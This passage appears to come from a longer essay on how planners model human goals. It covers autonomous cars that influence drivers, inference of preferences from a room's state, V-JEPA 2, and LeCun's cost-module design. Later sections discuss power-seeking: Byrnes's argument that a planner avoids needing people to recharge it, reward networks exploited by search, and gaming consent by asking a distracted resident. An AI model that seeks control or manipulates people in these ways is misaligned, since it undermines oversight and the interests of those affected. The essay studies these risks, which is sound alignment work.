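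u<sub>R</sub>* = the u<sub>R</sub> that maximises R<sub>R</sub>(u<sub>R</sub>, u<sub>H</sub>*(u<sub>R</sub>)).

The car carried out only the first step of this plan, observed what happened and planned again.

A simplified case shows what the driver's reward contributes. Suppose the car has merged in front of a driver and is travelling at u metres per second. She picks her own speed v to maximise

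−(v − 30)² − 2(v − u)².

The driver likes to travel at 30 m/s and dislikes going faster or slower than the car ahead. If that car's speed is u, her best speed is v = (30 + 2u)/3. She drives at 30 when the car ahead does, and slows to 28 when it slows to 27. A driver who cared a quarter as much about matching speeds would have a weight of 0.5 in place of the 2, and would slow only to 29. Changing the weight changes the predicted response, so the prediction depends on the driver's goal.

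Real plans involve many steps of steering and acceleration, so the car improves its plan little by little. To do so, it has to know how much the driver's best response would shift if the plan changed slightly. Sadigh and colleagues calculate this from the shape of her reward function:

∂u<sub>H</sub>*/∂u<sub>R</sub> = −(∂²R<sub>H</sub>/∂u<sub>H</sub>²)<sup>−1</sup> · ∂²R<sub>H</sub>/∂u<sub>H</sub>∂u<sub>R</sub>.

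In the example, the two second derivatives are −6 and 4, so she slows by 4/6, or two thirds, of a metre per second for every metre per second that the car ahead slows.

The method assumes that the driver knows what the car is about to do. Sadigh argues that this is reasonable because each plan is short enough for people to extrapolate, but accepts that the model would not work well with an adversary.

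### What the car did to drivers

Ten people, each with at least two years of driving experience, then drove in the simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the car was rewarded for avoiding collisions and driving fast. In the experimental conditions, the researchers added a term to the reward for some effect on the human driver. The manoeuvres in the table came from the car's planning, and the researchers did not program them.

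| Added reward | What the car did | What people did | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drives slowly | Merged in front of them | Drove more slowly | F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Human moves left, or right | Blocked two lanes | Moved to the intended side | F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| Human crosses a junction first | Backed up slightly | Went first more often | χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

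The p-values mean that differences this large would almost never arise by chance, but they do not measure the size of the effects. People also did not respond exactly as the model predicted. In the first scenario, they slowed down as intended, but their speeds differed from those of a simulated driver who fitted the model perfectly. Their responses were still notably reliable, given that the car had learned its model from a single driver.

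Sadigh and colleagues gave the planner the driver's goals as a function it could evaluate for any plan. But their experiment doesn't show that the planner needed those goals, because the cars they compared had different rewards but all used the same model of the driver. A car with the rule "drivers brake when someone merges in front of them" might have slowed people down just as well.

In the study, the car could make people brake because it modelled them as wanting to avoid a collision. Its reward had no term for whether they got what they wanted. Even when its only task was to reach a destination quickly, it would merge in front of a human driver.

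The same knowledge of drivers can serve other objectives, which a designer has to set. The car in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) has an extra term for courtesy in its reward and leaves people more space when it merges. It may even block another automated vehicle so that a person can go ahead safely. Adding this term also made the model's paths significantly closer to those of real drivers in a set of traffic recordings, which suggests that people give some weight to what other drivers want. A later overview of this line of work, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, presents influence as a way to make traffic safer.

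### Acting to find out what a driver wants

A single reward function won't fit every driver. Some brake for a merging car, others refuse to, and someone looking at a phone may not notice it. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car estimates the other driver's reward function during the encounter and chooses some of its actions to learn more about that driver. It might edge into the next lane or inch forward at a junction to see whether the driver reacts.

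Suppose the car gives a driver a 50% chance of being attentive. If it stays in its lane, attentive and distracted drivers both carry on at the same speed, and the estimate remains at 50%. If it edges over, perhaps 90% of attentive drivers slow down but only 10% of distracted ones do. When she slows, the probability that she is attentive becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%.

Swapping the wires behind a visitor's two buttons similarly separated her possible motives, by creating a situation in which they lead to different behaviour. A planner can create such a situation, which a forecaster trained on recordings cannot do. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues report that probing drivers identified their internal states much more accurately than passive observation did and made the car more efficient.

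The probing car estimates attention and driving style, which are not quite goals. It also has only a few candidate reward functions, so it will assign an unusual driver to whichever fits best, even if none fits well.

### When it helps to assume goals

Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction), made the comparison that the 2016 study lacked. They gave one car a model that assumes the other driver is maximising a reward and learns that reward's weights. Another car used a neural network, which they call a black box, to predict the driver's actions from both cars' recent movements and its own plan, without assuming that the driver wants anything. The planning method was the same with either model, so differences in driving came from the models.

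The other driver was a program, which let the researchers control how far it departed from the goal model's assumptions. The automated car started behind it and earned a reward for getting ahead without a collision. The best strategy was to move slightly off the centre of the lane and make the other driver give way. The researchers measured the car's reward in 25 test situations and trained each model 30 times with each amount of training data.

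When the simulated driver behaved exactly as the goal model assumed, that model did best and needed the least data. A black-box model trained on the same demonstrations never learned to pass. The demonstrations showed the driver reacting to cars on other paths, so they did not cover the situations the planner kept producing. Small errors also build up when a model predicts a sequence of actions, because each wrong prediction leads to a less familiar situation. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps can quadruple the error.

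The black box improved greatly when Choudhury and colleagues repeatedly let the car drive, recorded how the other driver responded and retrained the network on those responses. It then came close to the goal model, but needed about 100 times as much data. They also tried a car that learned what to do by trial and error, without modelling the driver. That car needed several orders of magnitude more data again and still did worse.

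The researchers then changed the simulated driver in seven ways and compared the goal model with the black box that learned from its own interactions.

| Change to the simulated driver | Model that led to better driving |
|---|---|
| Cannot see cars in its blind spots | Goals |
| Dislikes having a car in its blind spot | Goals |
| Leaves the lane as soon as a car turns towards it | Goals |
| Can brake, accelerate and turn only half as hard | Goals |
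| Minds a nearby car more in some directions than others | Goals at first, black box after 900 samples |
| Plans only one step ahead | Goals at first, black box after 500 samples |
| Stops dead when a car comes up close behind | Black box, by a wide margin |

When the other driver plans only one step ahead, the goal model does better with little data and the black box does better with more. After about 250 samples, the car with the goal model had learned to change lanes and get past, while the car with the black box was still hitting the other vehicle. After 2,500 samples, the first car drove much as before, but the second had learned to stay in the lane and force the short-sighted driver out. The goal model could not learn this from any amount of data, because it assumed that the driver looked further ahead.

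The first three rows of the table are weaker evidence for the goal model than they seem. A car passing from behind is almost never in the other driver's blind spot, and the two cars start in the same lane, so the changes in those rows hardly affected what the driver did.

The goal model also handled distribution shift better. The researchers tested models trained on the original driver on the changed drivers, without further training. Both kinds did worse, but the goal model outperformed the black box in every case, including those where a retrained black box would have outperformed it. This supports the argument that goals help a planner predict responses to unfamiliar actions, and suggests that even a partly wrong account of what people want can be useful.

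But using a simulated driver gives the goal model an advantage, because except when it panicked, the driver chose its actions by maximising a weighted sum of features, most of which the researchers had also given to the model. Real drivers may not choose their actions this way. Choudhury and colleagues warn that their changes may not represent how real people differ from the model, and that they studied only one task.

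The black box is evidence against the claim that a planner must model what people want. With enough data, the car planned well using it and even learned to push another driver out of the lane. The black box might have represented something like a goal internally, but the researchers did not look for one. Its main disadvantage is that it had to learn from a car that was still making mistakes around the driver, while the goal model learned from recordings of driving. With real people, collecting that data could be expensive or dangerous.

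### An unbroken vase

A planner can also learn what people want when no one is in sight. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), a robot arrives in a room where someone called Alice has been living. She tells it to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still unbroken, so she has probably been taking care not to knock it over.

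Suppose she has crossed the room five times, and each time she could have walked through the vase or around it equally quickly. If she did not care about the vase, she would choose at random, and the probability of it surviving all five crossings would be (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%. If she cared and went around it 99% of the time, the probability would be 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 95%. A robot that initially considered the two possibilities equally likely should be about 97% sure that she cares once it sees the vase intact. It can infer much less about whether she likes walking on the carpet, because the room looks the same whether or not she has walked on it.

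Shah and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm. For each possible set of reward weights θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the room's present state s<sub>0</sub>:

P(s<sub>0</sub> | θ) = Σ<sub>pasts ending in s<sub>0</sub></sub> P(past | θ).

It then looks for the weights that make the present state most probable. The robot adds the resulting reward to the one for its task and plans its actions to maximise the sum. The planner in the 2016 driving study used a person's goals to predict her actions, whereas the robot also includes them in its own objective.

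The researchers tested the algorithm in small grid worlds against a robot that considered only its task and two that tried to avoid side effects. One of the two was penalized for any change to the room, and the other for actions that made some states harder to reach than if it had done nothing.

| Test | Task only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
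| Vase on the way to the door | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Moving toy train in the room as well | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Apples to pick, with no stated task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Toy train that needs a new battery | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Vase far from where Alice walked | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

In the second test, the robot penalized for any change immediately broke the train to stop it moving. Shah and colleagues' robot gave no weight to the train's position, because Alice's wants did not help to explain it. In the third test, their robot saw two apples in a basket that had once been empty, inferred that Alice wanted apples in baskets, and picked more.

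The battery test shows that the method can infer a useful goal, but that ambiguity remains when several rewards fit the same behaviour. The room had started with two batteries, and now one was left and the train was running. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and put in the second battery before the first ran out. It also inferred that she disliked having batteries around, since a wish for fewer batteries would explain the room almost as well. The second inference did no harm in the test, but in a real home it might lead a robot to throw spare batteries away.

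In the last test, the researchers gave the robot Alice's exact starting point, and the vase stood far from any route she had reason to take. The unbroken vase was therefore no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked straight through it. When the researchers instead told the robot that she might have started anywhere, it considered routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase, and it left the vase intact.

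### What the robot had to know about Alice

The inference depends heavily on what the researchers supplied. They gave the robot an exact model of how the room worked, including that walking into a vase breaks it and that apples don't get into baskets by themselves. They also listed the features Alice might care about, such as the number of broken vases, and assumed that she chose her actions by the usual exponential rule. That last assumption matters because the room would look the same if Alice had wanted the vase smashed but reliably chose actions that worked against her goal.

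The robot also had to assume how long she had been there. If it assumed too short a time, it remained unsure what she wanted, because one or two actions can serve many goals. If it assumed too long a time, it became more confident about what to avoid, since the vase had apparently survived for longer. But it also became less likely to pick apples, because someone who has collected only two in 100 steps doesn't seem to want them much.

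Some preferences leave no evidence of this kind. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the air but did not put it there. The algorithm would not infer that they care about it.

The study helps separate a model of the world from a model of what people want. A perfect model of how the room works will predict that the vase stays whole if nobody touches it, but this prediction contains no information about Alice's preferences. The robot infers those only when it works out how the room came to be as it is, using its knowledge of the room and an assumption about how she chooses. A planner with an excellent world model might never make that inference unless a designer built it in.

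Adding up every possible past is practical only in very small worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the sum with neural networks that learn to simulate human actions backwards in time. In simulated bodies with realistic physics, the method could reproduce a particular skill after seeing a single state from an expert performance. The expert was a computer policy that performed the skill as well as possible, so the assumption that the expert chooses well was true by design.

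### Work in 2025 and 2026

Newer research uses more realistic settings. Sadigh and colleagues' participants saw the road from above on a screen, whereas those in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) drove in virtual reality and met an autonomous car at junctions. The study examined how people are influenced when the car's behaviour depends on theirs.

Wang and colleagues write in a 2025 survey that forecasters usually still give planners predicted paths, and that a poorly chosen link between the two can lose information. A path does not show how the person would react if the robot did something else, so a planner that receives only paths risks freezing like the robots of 2010. Wang and colleagues call for training the forecaster and planner together.

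Assistive robots can now estimate what a person knows. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents a household robot that tracks where a person believes things are. In the main scenario, the parents leave a tidy house, the children throw a party, and a parent comes home to find most of the objects moved. The robot follows the parent around with a camera. From the parent's position and posture, it works out which objects must have come into view and updates its record of the parent's beliefs. When it loses sight of the parent, it assumes a plausible route between the two sightings and fills in what was visible along the way.

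The robot then compares this record with its own map of the house. If the parent is about to cook and wrongly thinks the frying pan is in its usual cupboard, the robot can say where it is. A language model decides which of the misplaced objects matter for the activity. Kolb and colleagues' robot can therefore draw on what the model has learned about cooking or laundry, whereas Shah and colleagues had to write out by hand every feature Alice might care about. The researchers tested the system mostly in simulation, but also ran it on a real robot.

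The researchers tell the robot that the parent wants to cook, which is one of nine possible activities, along with others such as washing the dishes or reading a book. The robot therefore infers beliefs but is given the goal. It could be useful without inferring what anyone wants, as long as people are willing to tell it.

An inference like the one about the vase could fail in a shared home. A robot that arrived the morning after the party and assumed that the parent had arranged the house would conclude that the parent liked it that way. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling a room as the work of several people with different goals. The robot would then have to infer who moved what. It would also have to estimate what each person knew, since a parent who leaves a bottle behind the sofa may not have seen it.

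## A planner whose objective sits outside its world model

Shah and colleagues' robot acted on what it inferred about Alice only because the researchers had added that inference to its objective. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2022) proposes a general design for intelligent machines that also separates prediction from objectives. A world model predicts the results of possible actions, a separate cost module scores those results, and the system carries out the actions with the lowest cost. The world model could contain a great deal of information about what people want while the objective ignored all of it.

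Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists six modules. In slides for a later talk, LeCun (2023) called such designs "objective-driven AI" and gave each module a job. Perception estimates the current state of the world, and a short-term memory stores past states and their costs. A configurator sets up the other modules for the task. An actor looks for the sequence of actions that minimises

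C(ŝ<sub>1</sub>) + C(ŝ<sub>2</sub>) + … + C(ŝ<sub>T</sub>),

where ŝ<sub>1</sub> to ŝ<sub>T</sub> are the states that the world model predicts if the system takes those actions.

The cost C has two parts. The first is the intrinsic cost, which designers write and which never changes. It measures what LeCun calls "discomfort", such as a nearly empty battery or too much force on a robot's arm. The second is the critic, a network trained to predict future intrinsic costs.

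### Tidying a kitchen

Suppose a resident asks a robot of this kind to tidy the kitchen. Six items are on the counter, including a cookbook she wants left open for later. The configurator first adapts the other modules to the request. VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* gives the example of looking for something to drive in a nail, where perception has to pick out heavy, solid objects and the cost has to reflect whether an object is within reach and easy to wield. In the kitchen, the cost might be 1 for every item still on the counter after ten minutes, plus 0.1 for each item the robot puts away, or 0.2 if the item goes on a high shelf.

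The actor proposes three plans, and the world model predicts how each will turn out.

| Plan | Predicted items out after ten minutes | Effort | Cost if her wish doesn't count | Cost if moving the book adds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put everything in its usual place | 1, because she gets the book out again | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Leave the cookbook, put away the rest | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Put the cookbook on a high shelf and the rest away | 0, because she can't find the book | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.7 |

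If the planner uses her wish only to predict what she will do, the robot puts the book on the high shelf. The world model correctly predicts that she will look for the book, and the planner uses this forecast to keep it off the counter, much as Sadigh and colleagues' car made drivers brake by relying on their wish to avoid a collision. If the cost function also adds 2 for moving something she wants left out, the plan with the lowest total cost is to leave the book where it is.

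The resident could also mention the cookbook when she makes her request. The configurator could then add the extra cost without inferring what she wants. For everything she doesn't mention, the robot would have to rely on its world model or on costs its designers wrote in advance.

### Which choices a summary keeps

LeCun's preferred world model predicts an abstract summary of a scene instead of its pixels. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, a network called an encoder turns video into a long list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, estimates the numbers for a hidden part of the video from those for the visible part. Training minimises

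‖P(E(x)) − E′(y)‖<sub>1</sub>,

where x is the visible part, y is the full video, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and E′ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences, counted only over the hidden parts. Using a slow copy helps to prevent a useless solution in which every video gets the same summary.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues explain in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) that this approach focuses on the predictable parts of a scene, such as the path of a moving object. It can ignore details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, which a model that predicts pixels must try to predict.

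A person's choice could be predictable from the video or not. At the junction where 70% of walkers turn left for the café, suppose that one number in the summary is 0 for a left turn and 1 for a right turn. If nothing in the video reveals the choice in advance, the best single prediction is 0, which leaves an average error of 0.3. An encoder that leaves this number out avoids the error. If every walker's clothes or luggage reveals the destination, the predictor can get the number right, so leaving it out doesn't reduce the error. On this simplified account, a JEPA model tends to keep the choices that can be predicted from something visible and may drop the rest.

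The usual training makes it easier for the model to keep information about people's choices, because the model fills in hidden parts of a video instead of forecasting what comes next. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, describe how the original V-JEPA learns from clips in which a large block of the picture is hidden throughout while the rest stays visible. If the block hides a walker at the junction but later frames show her friend following her to the left, the model can work out which way she turned. It may therefore learn to represent turns that nobody could have predicted, without representing the reasons for them.

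### Anticipating a cook's next action

V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video. To test whether it could anticipate human actions, Assran and colleagues used 100 hours of cooking video, filmed from the cook's viewpoint in 45 kitchens. Each clip ended one second before an action began. They left V-JEPA 2 unchanged and trained a smaller network, called a probe, to name the coming action from V-JEPA 2's internal summary of the clip and its prediction for one second later.

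The probe had 3,568 possible actions to choose from, each a verb and a noun, such as "wash sink". On average across the types of action, the right one was among its top five guesses 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. Larger versions of V-JEPA 2 did better, with the score rising from 32.7% for a model with 300 million parameters to 38.0% for one with a billion at the same video resolution. The summaries evidently retain a good deal of information about what people are about to do.

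It is less clear that they retain what people want. In one clip, the probe correctly predicted "wash sink", and its other predictions included "turn on water", "clean wall" and "rinse sponge", which the cook was already doing. The objects in view and the current action narrow down the next second considerably, as a pedestrian's velocity does. Accuracy fell at longer horizons, where knowing whether someone was making tea or cleaning up should matter more. Assran and colleagues also tested only kitchens and a fixed list of actions.

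The probe has four transformer layers, so it can do far more computation than the weighted sums used on traffic forecasters. Its score shows that the summaries contain information about upcoming actions, but not that a simple readout could recover it. The researchers also did not edit the summaries to see whether the predictions would change.

Training on video can nevertheless teach a model things that nobody labelled. Garrido and colleagues used surprise scores to test the original V-JEPA on pairs of possible and impossible videos. It scored 98% on IntPhys, which covers matters such as whether hidden objects continue to exist, and 66% and 62% on two other tests, where guessing gives 50%. A model that predicts pixels did only slightly better than untrained networks.

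This result makes it more plausible that such a model could also learn about goals, but objects persist in almost every video, whereas goals differ from person to person and are often invisible. V-JEPA was also close to chance on collisions and on whether one solid object can pass through another. The researchers suggest this may be because interactions are less common in its training data. The tests included no people or other agents. Xu and Cai also found, with other V-JEPA models, that a correct surprise score can come from errors in an irrelevant part of the picture.

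### A goal given as a picture

V-JEPA 2 is trained on video without data about actions. To make a version that can plan, called V-JEPA 2-AC, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The predictor takes the arm's movements as input and predicts the encoder's next summary. The recordings were not labeled with the task or whether the arm succeeded.

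The researchers give the robot a goal by showing it a photograph of the result they want. The encoder turns the photograph into a summary z<sub>goal</sub>, and the planner looks for the movements a that minimise

‖P(a; s, z) − z<sub>goal</sub>‖<sub>1</sub>,

where s is the arm's position and z is the summary of the current camera image. It tries 800 random sequences of movements, keeps the best, samples new ones near them and repeats the process ten times. The arm then makes the first movement and the planner starts again. Each movement takes about 16 seconds to plan.

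In two laboratories that did not appear in the training video, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. This required three photographs: the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place.

This is a working example of a planner whose objective comes from outside its world model, though it is much simpler than LeCun's full design. If the task were to tidy a kitchen, the resident's wishes would affect the plan only through whoever took the photograph. The photograph would also specify too much. Its summary contains 16 × 16 × 1,408 = 360,448 numbers, and the formula counts a difference in any of them, whether the cause is a misplaced cup or the resident sitting in a different chair. If the encoder drops a detail, such as which of two similar-looking letters the resident still needs, the planner can't take it into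 account. Assran and colleagues suggest that future robots could take goals in words.

LeCun left Meta, where this work was done, in late 2025 and now develops world models at his company AMI, which has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). It also reports that studies by researchers close to him in May 2026 supported the theory behind JEPA but found current models brittle. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports from a conference in July that LeCun still considers large language models a dead end. That month AMI's Pascale Fung argued for JEPA over world models that generate video, according to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. But AMI has said little about its own models. In September Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2 and now leads world models at AMI, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would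 not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. V-JEPA 2 therefore remains one of the most detailed public examples of LeCun's approach.

### Pointing the cost at something in the world model

Even if a world model tracks which objects the resident wants left out, the designers still have to connect the cost function to that information. Wentworth's molecular simulation was an extreme case of this problem, because it contained people's wishes but no rule for finding them. For a neural network, the rule might be a probe that reads the summary of each predicted state and outputs how many objects the robot has moved against the resident's wishes.

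Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that finding the right numbers is not enough, because people's values concern things in the world as people conceive of it, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. People infer these things from what they see and hear, and can be wrong about them. A person can care about the happiness of ghosts, but if there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to what she cares about. An AI that used her model of the world would share her mistakes, but a better model might contain nothing that matches her concepts.

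She also wants things to be good, not just to look good to her. Wentworth imagines an AI that learns what someone values by asking her to rank pictures of possible worlds. In one world, there is a genocide in a distant country, but the pictures don't show it, so she ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. If she gives a low rank to pictures with mass graves in the news, the AI may conclude that she wants mass killings kept out of the news. A kitchen robot that learned from photographs could make a similar but smaller mistake by putting dirty plates in the cupboards.

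These examples make a strong case that pointing at someone's values in general is hard. But pointing at a wish to keep a cookbook on the counter looks much easier, because the resident and the robot can both represent the book and the counter.

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth suggests that ordinary training might connect the objective to the world model by itself. Engineers would first train a model to predict the world, and he hopes it would end up with a simple representation of human values. They would then train a second system, which could use the first model, on data about what people want. Such data are always imperfect. People who rate photographs of tidied kitchens, for example, reward whatever looks tidy to them. But if the ratings are noisy enough, "what the resident wants" may fit them about as well as "what raters approve of". The second system might then settle on the resident's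 wishes, because the predictive model already represents them.

The data would have to be good enough to favour human values over most alternatives, but not so good that the system learned to predict the raters instead. Wentworth says there may be no such middle ground. He gave the method a 10 to 20% chance of working if the predictive model has a simple representation of human values, which he considered 70% likely. His overall estimate was about 10%. The failure he most expected was that training would produce a system that only appears to do what people want.

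### Reading the whole world model

Another approach is to learn to read the world model before building the planner. Ruthenis (2023) argues in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that engineers who could read and edit an AI's world model would not need to understand the rest of the AI. They could retrain the AI to pursue a concept found in its world model. Or they could keep only the world model and either train a new decision-maker on top of it or write the planning algorithm by hand. LeCun's design makes the last two options easier to imagine, since its planner is already a separate part.

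Ruthenis expects world models to be readable partly because many other parts of an AI have to use them. If a planner must be able to look up any fact, the facts should be in a consistent format, and someone who worked out that format could read the whole world model. Ruthenis acknowledges that the evidence from 2023 was mixed. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it wrote about the tower as if it stood there, but did not mention the tower when writing about Rome.

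Ruthenis considers several targets besides human values: the process by which people work out their values, a willingness to accept correction, and doing what an instruction was meant to achieve. The last fits the kitchen example best, because "tidy" leaves out most of what the resident means by it.

In the comments, one reader was very optimistic about finding objects such as chairs in a world model but very pessimistic about finding human values. He saw many promising methods for chairs, but the best one he knew for values was inverse reinforcement learning, which leaves too many possibilities open. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports him on that point. Another commenter argued that a world model may contain several variables that roughly match a human concept, and that its training determines which ones it has. If so, engineers can't train just any model and expect to find a suitable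 target in it later. Ruthenis conceded that human values might be that muddled, but expected the other targets to be more definite.

In a later proposal, *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, Ruthenis aims to produce a world model with no agent attached. Ruthenis acknowledges that even this would be hard to do safely, because any process powerful enough to create one might itself be dangerous.

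### Byrnes's objection

According to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, more than half of the main text of LeCun's paper concerns the world model, while everything specific about the intrinsic cost fits into a few paragraphs. LeCun suggests including hunger, pain and curiosity in the cost, along with social drives such as pleasure in human company and praise, and displeasure at people's pain.

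In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) argues that these suggestions would not produce a machine that people could control. Hunger, pain and curiosity would each give a capable planner a reason to gain power. For example, if people might refuse to recharge it, the planner could lower its expected cost by making sure it never had to ask them.

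The social drives are supposed to counteract this. LeCun does not explain how to build them, so Byrnes suggests a method. People would watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain. Engineers would train a network to reproduce the ratings, freeze it and put it in the cost module. Byrnes points out that the network might give its best score to a room full of people strapped to beds, drugged with heroin and thanking the machine. He does not predict that a robot would do exactly this, but he sees no good reason to rule out something similar.

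The planner makes such errors more likely to matter, because it searches for whatever scores best. Suppose that a network scores 999 plans in 1,000 correctly, but rates the remaining one, which is terrible, above all the others. A plan chosen at random has a 0.1% chance of being the terrible one. If a planner compares 800 random plans, as V-JEPA 2-AC does in each round of its search, the chance that it finds at least one such plan is

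1 − 0.999<sup>800</sup> ≈ 55%,

and it will then prefer that plan. The critic creates a second opportunity for error, since it has to estimate the cost of situations unlike any it has met.

A commenter objected that LeCun's cost module receives the world model's summary, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might reduce one problem but would make labelling harder, because people can judge whether someone in a video looks happy but not whether a list of internal numbers represents something good. The world model also keeps learning while the intrinsic cost stays the same, so the numbers the cost relies on could change meaning. Another commenter answered that engineers could make the world model learn slowly enough for people to keep up, perhaps with little change in any five-year period. Freezing the encoder, as Assran and colleagues did, prevents this change in meaning, but then the robot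 cannot learn distinctions that the encoder has missed.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) suggests changes to LeCun's design in response to Byrnes. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, since people's brains have some mechanism that makes them care about others, but he objects to building the rest of the system before finding it. His objection applies mainly to planners far more capable than V-JEPA 2-AC, which needs 16 seconds to plan a movement of at most about 13 cm.

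### Fixed costs and guardrails

LeCun says that such machines would be controllable because they could only minimise the costs that people gave them. Some of those costs would be guardrails, fixed terms that penalise dangerous behaviour whatever the task. In the 2022 paper, he argues that the intrinsic cost must never change, so that the system can't drift towards bad behaviour. He has also argued in *Scientific American* that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate.

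Guardrails work well when the danger is easy to measure. A large penalty for moving the arm quickly within a metre of a person would make the kitchen robot safer, and the robot would not need to know what that person wants. A rule can also sometimes replace knowledge of people's wishes. If the robot has to ask before it throws anything away, it does not need to predict which letters the resident wants to keep.

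But a capable planner could get around the second rule. If its world model predicts that she says yes to everything while she is on the phone, the best-scoring plan may be to her ask then. The designers could add a guardrail against that, but they would have to either anticipate each such plan or describe what they really want, which is her informed agreement. To describe that, the objective would have to refer to her state of mind, which brings back the pointing problem.

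Keeping the cost fixed doesn't help if it was wrong from the start. LeCun is right that intelligence need not include a wish to dominate, and Byrnes's argument doesn't assume that it does. The planner in his example seeks control because control lowers its cost. So the disagreement is about whether designers can write a fixed cost that even a powerful planner would minimize in acceptable ways. LeCun's few suggestions for the cost give little reason to think designers can do this.

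### How much the wish should count

This planner can use the resident's wish only if the world model's summary retains it and some readout recovers it. The readout must work on imagined states as well as recorded ones, and distinguish what she wants from what she will merely put up with. It must also keep working as the world model learns, and the cost module must take the readout's output as an input.

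Suppose engineers manage all of this, so that the cost module detects exactly when a plan would move something she wants left out. They still have to decide how much weight to give her wish. In the kitchen, leaving the cookbook out has a cost of 1.5, while putting it on the high shelf has a cost of 0.7 plus that weight. The robot leaves the book alone only if the weight is more than 0.8. At 0.5, it puts the book out of her reach despite having perfect information about what she wants. Better predictions would not change this, because the weight is not part of the world model.
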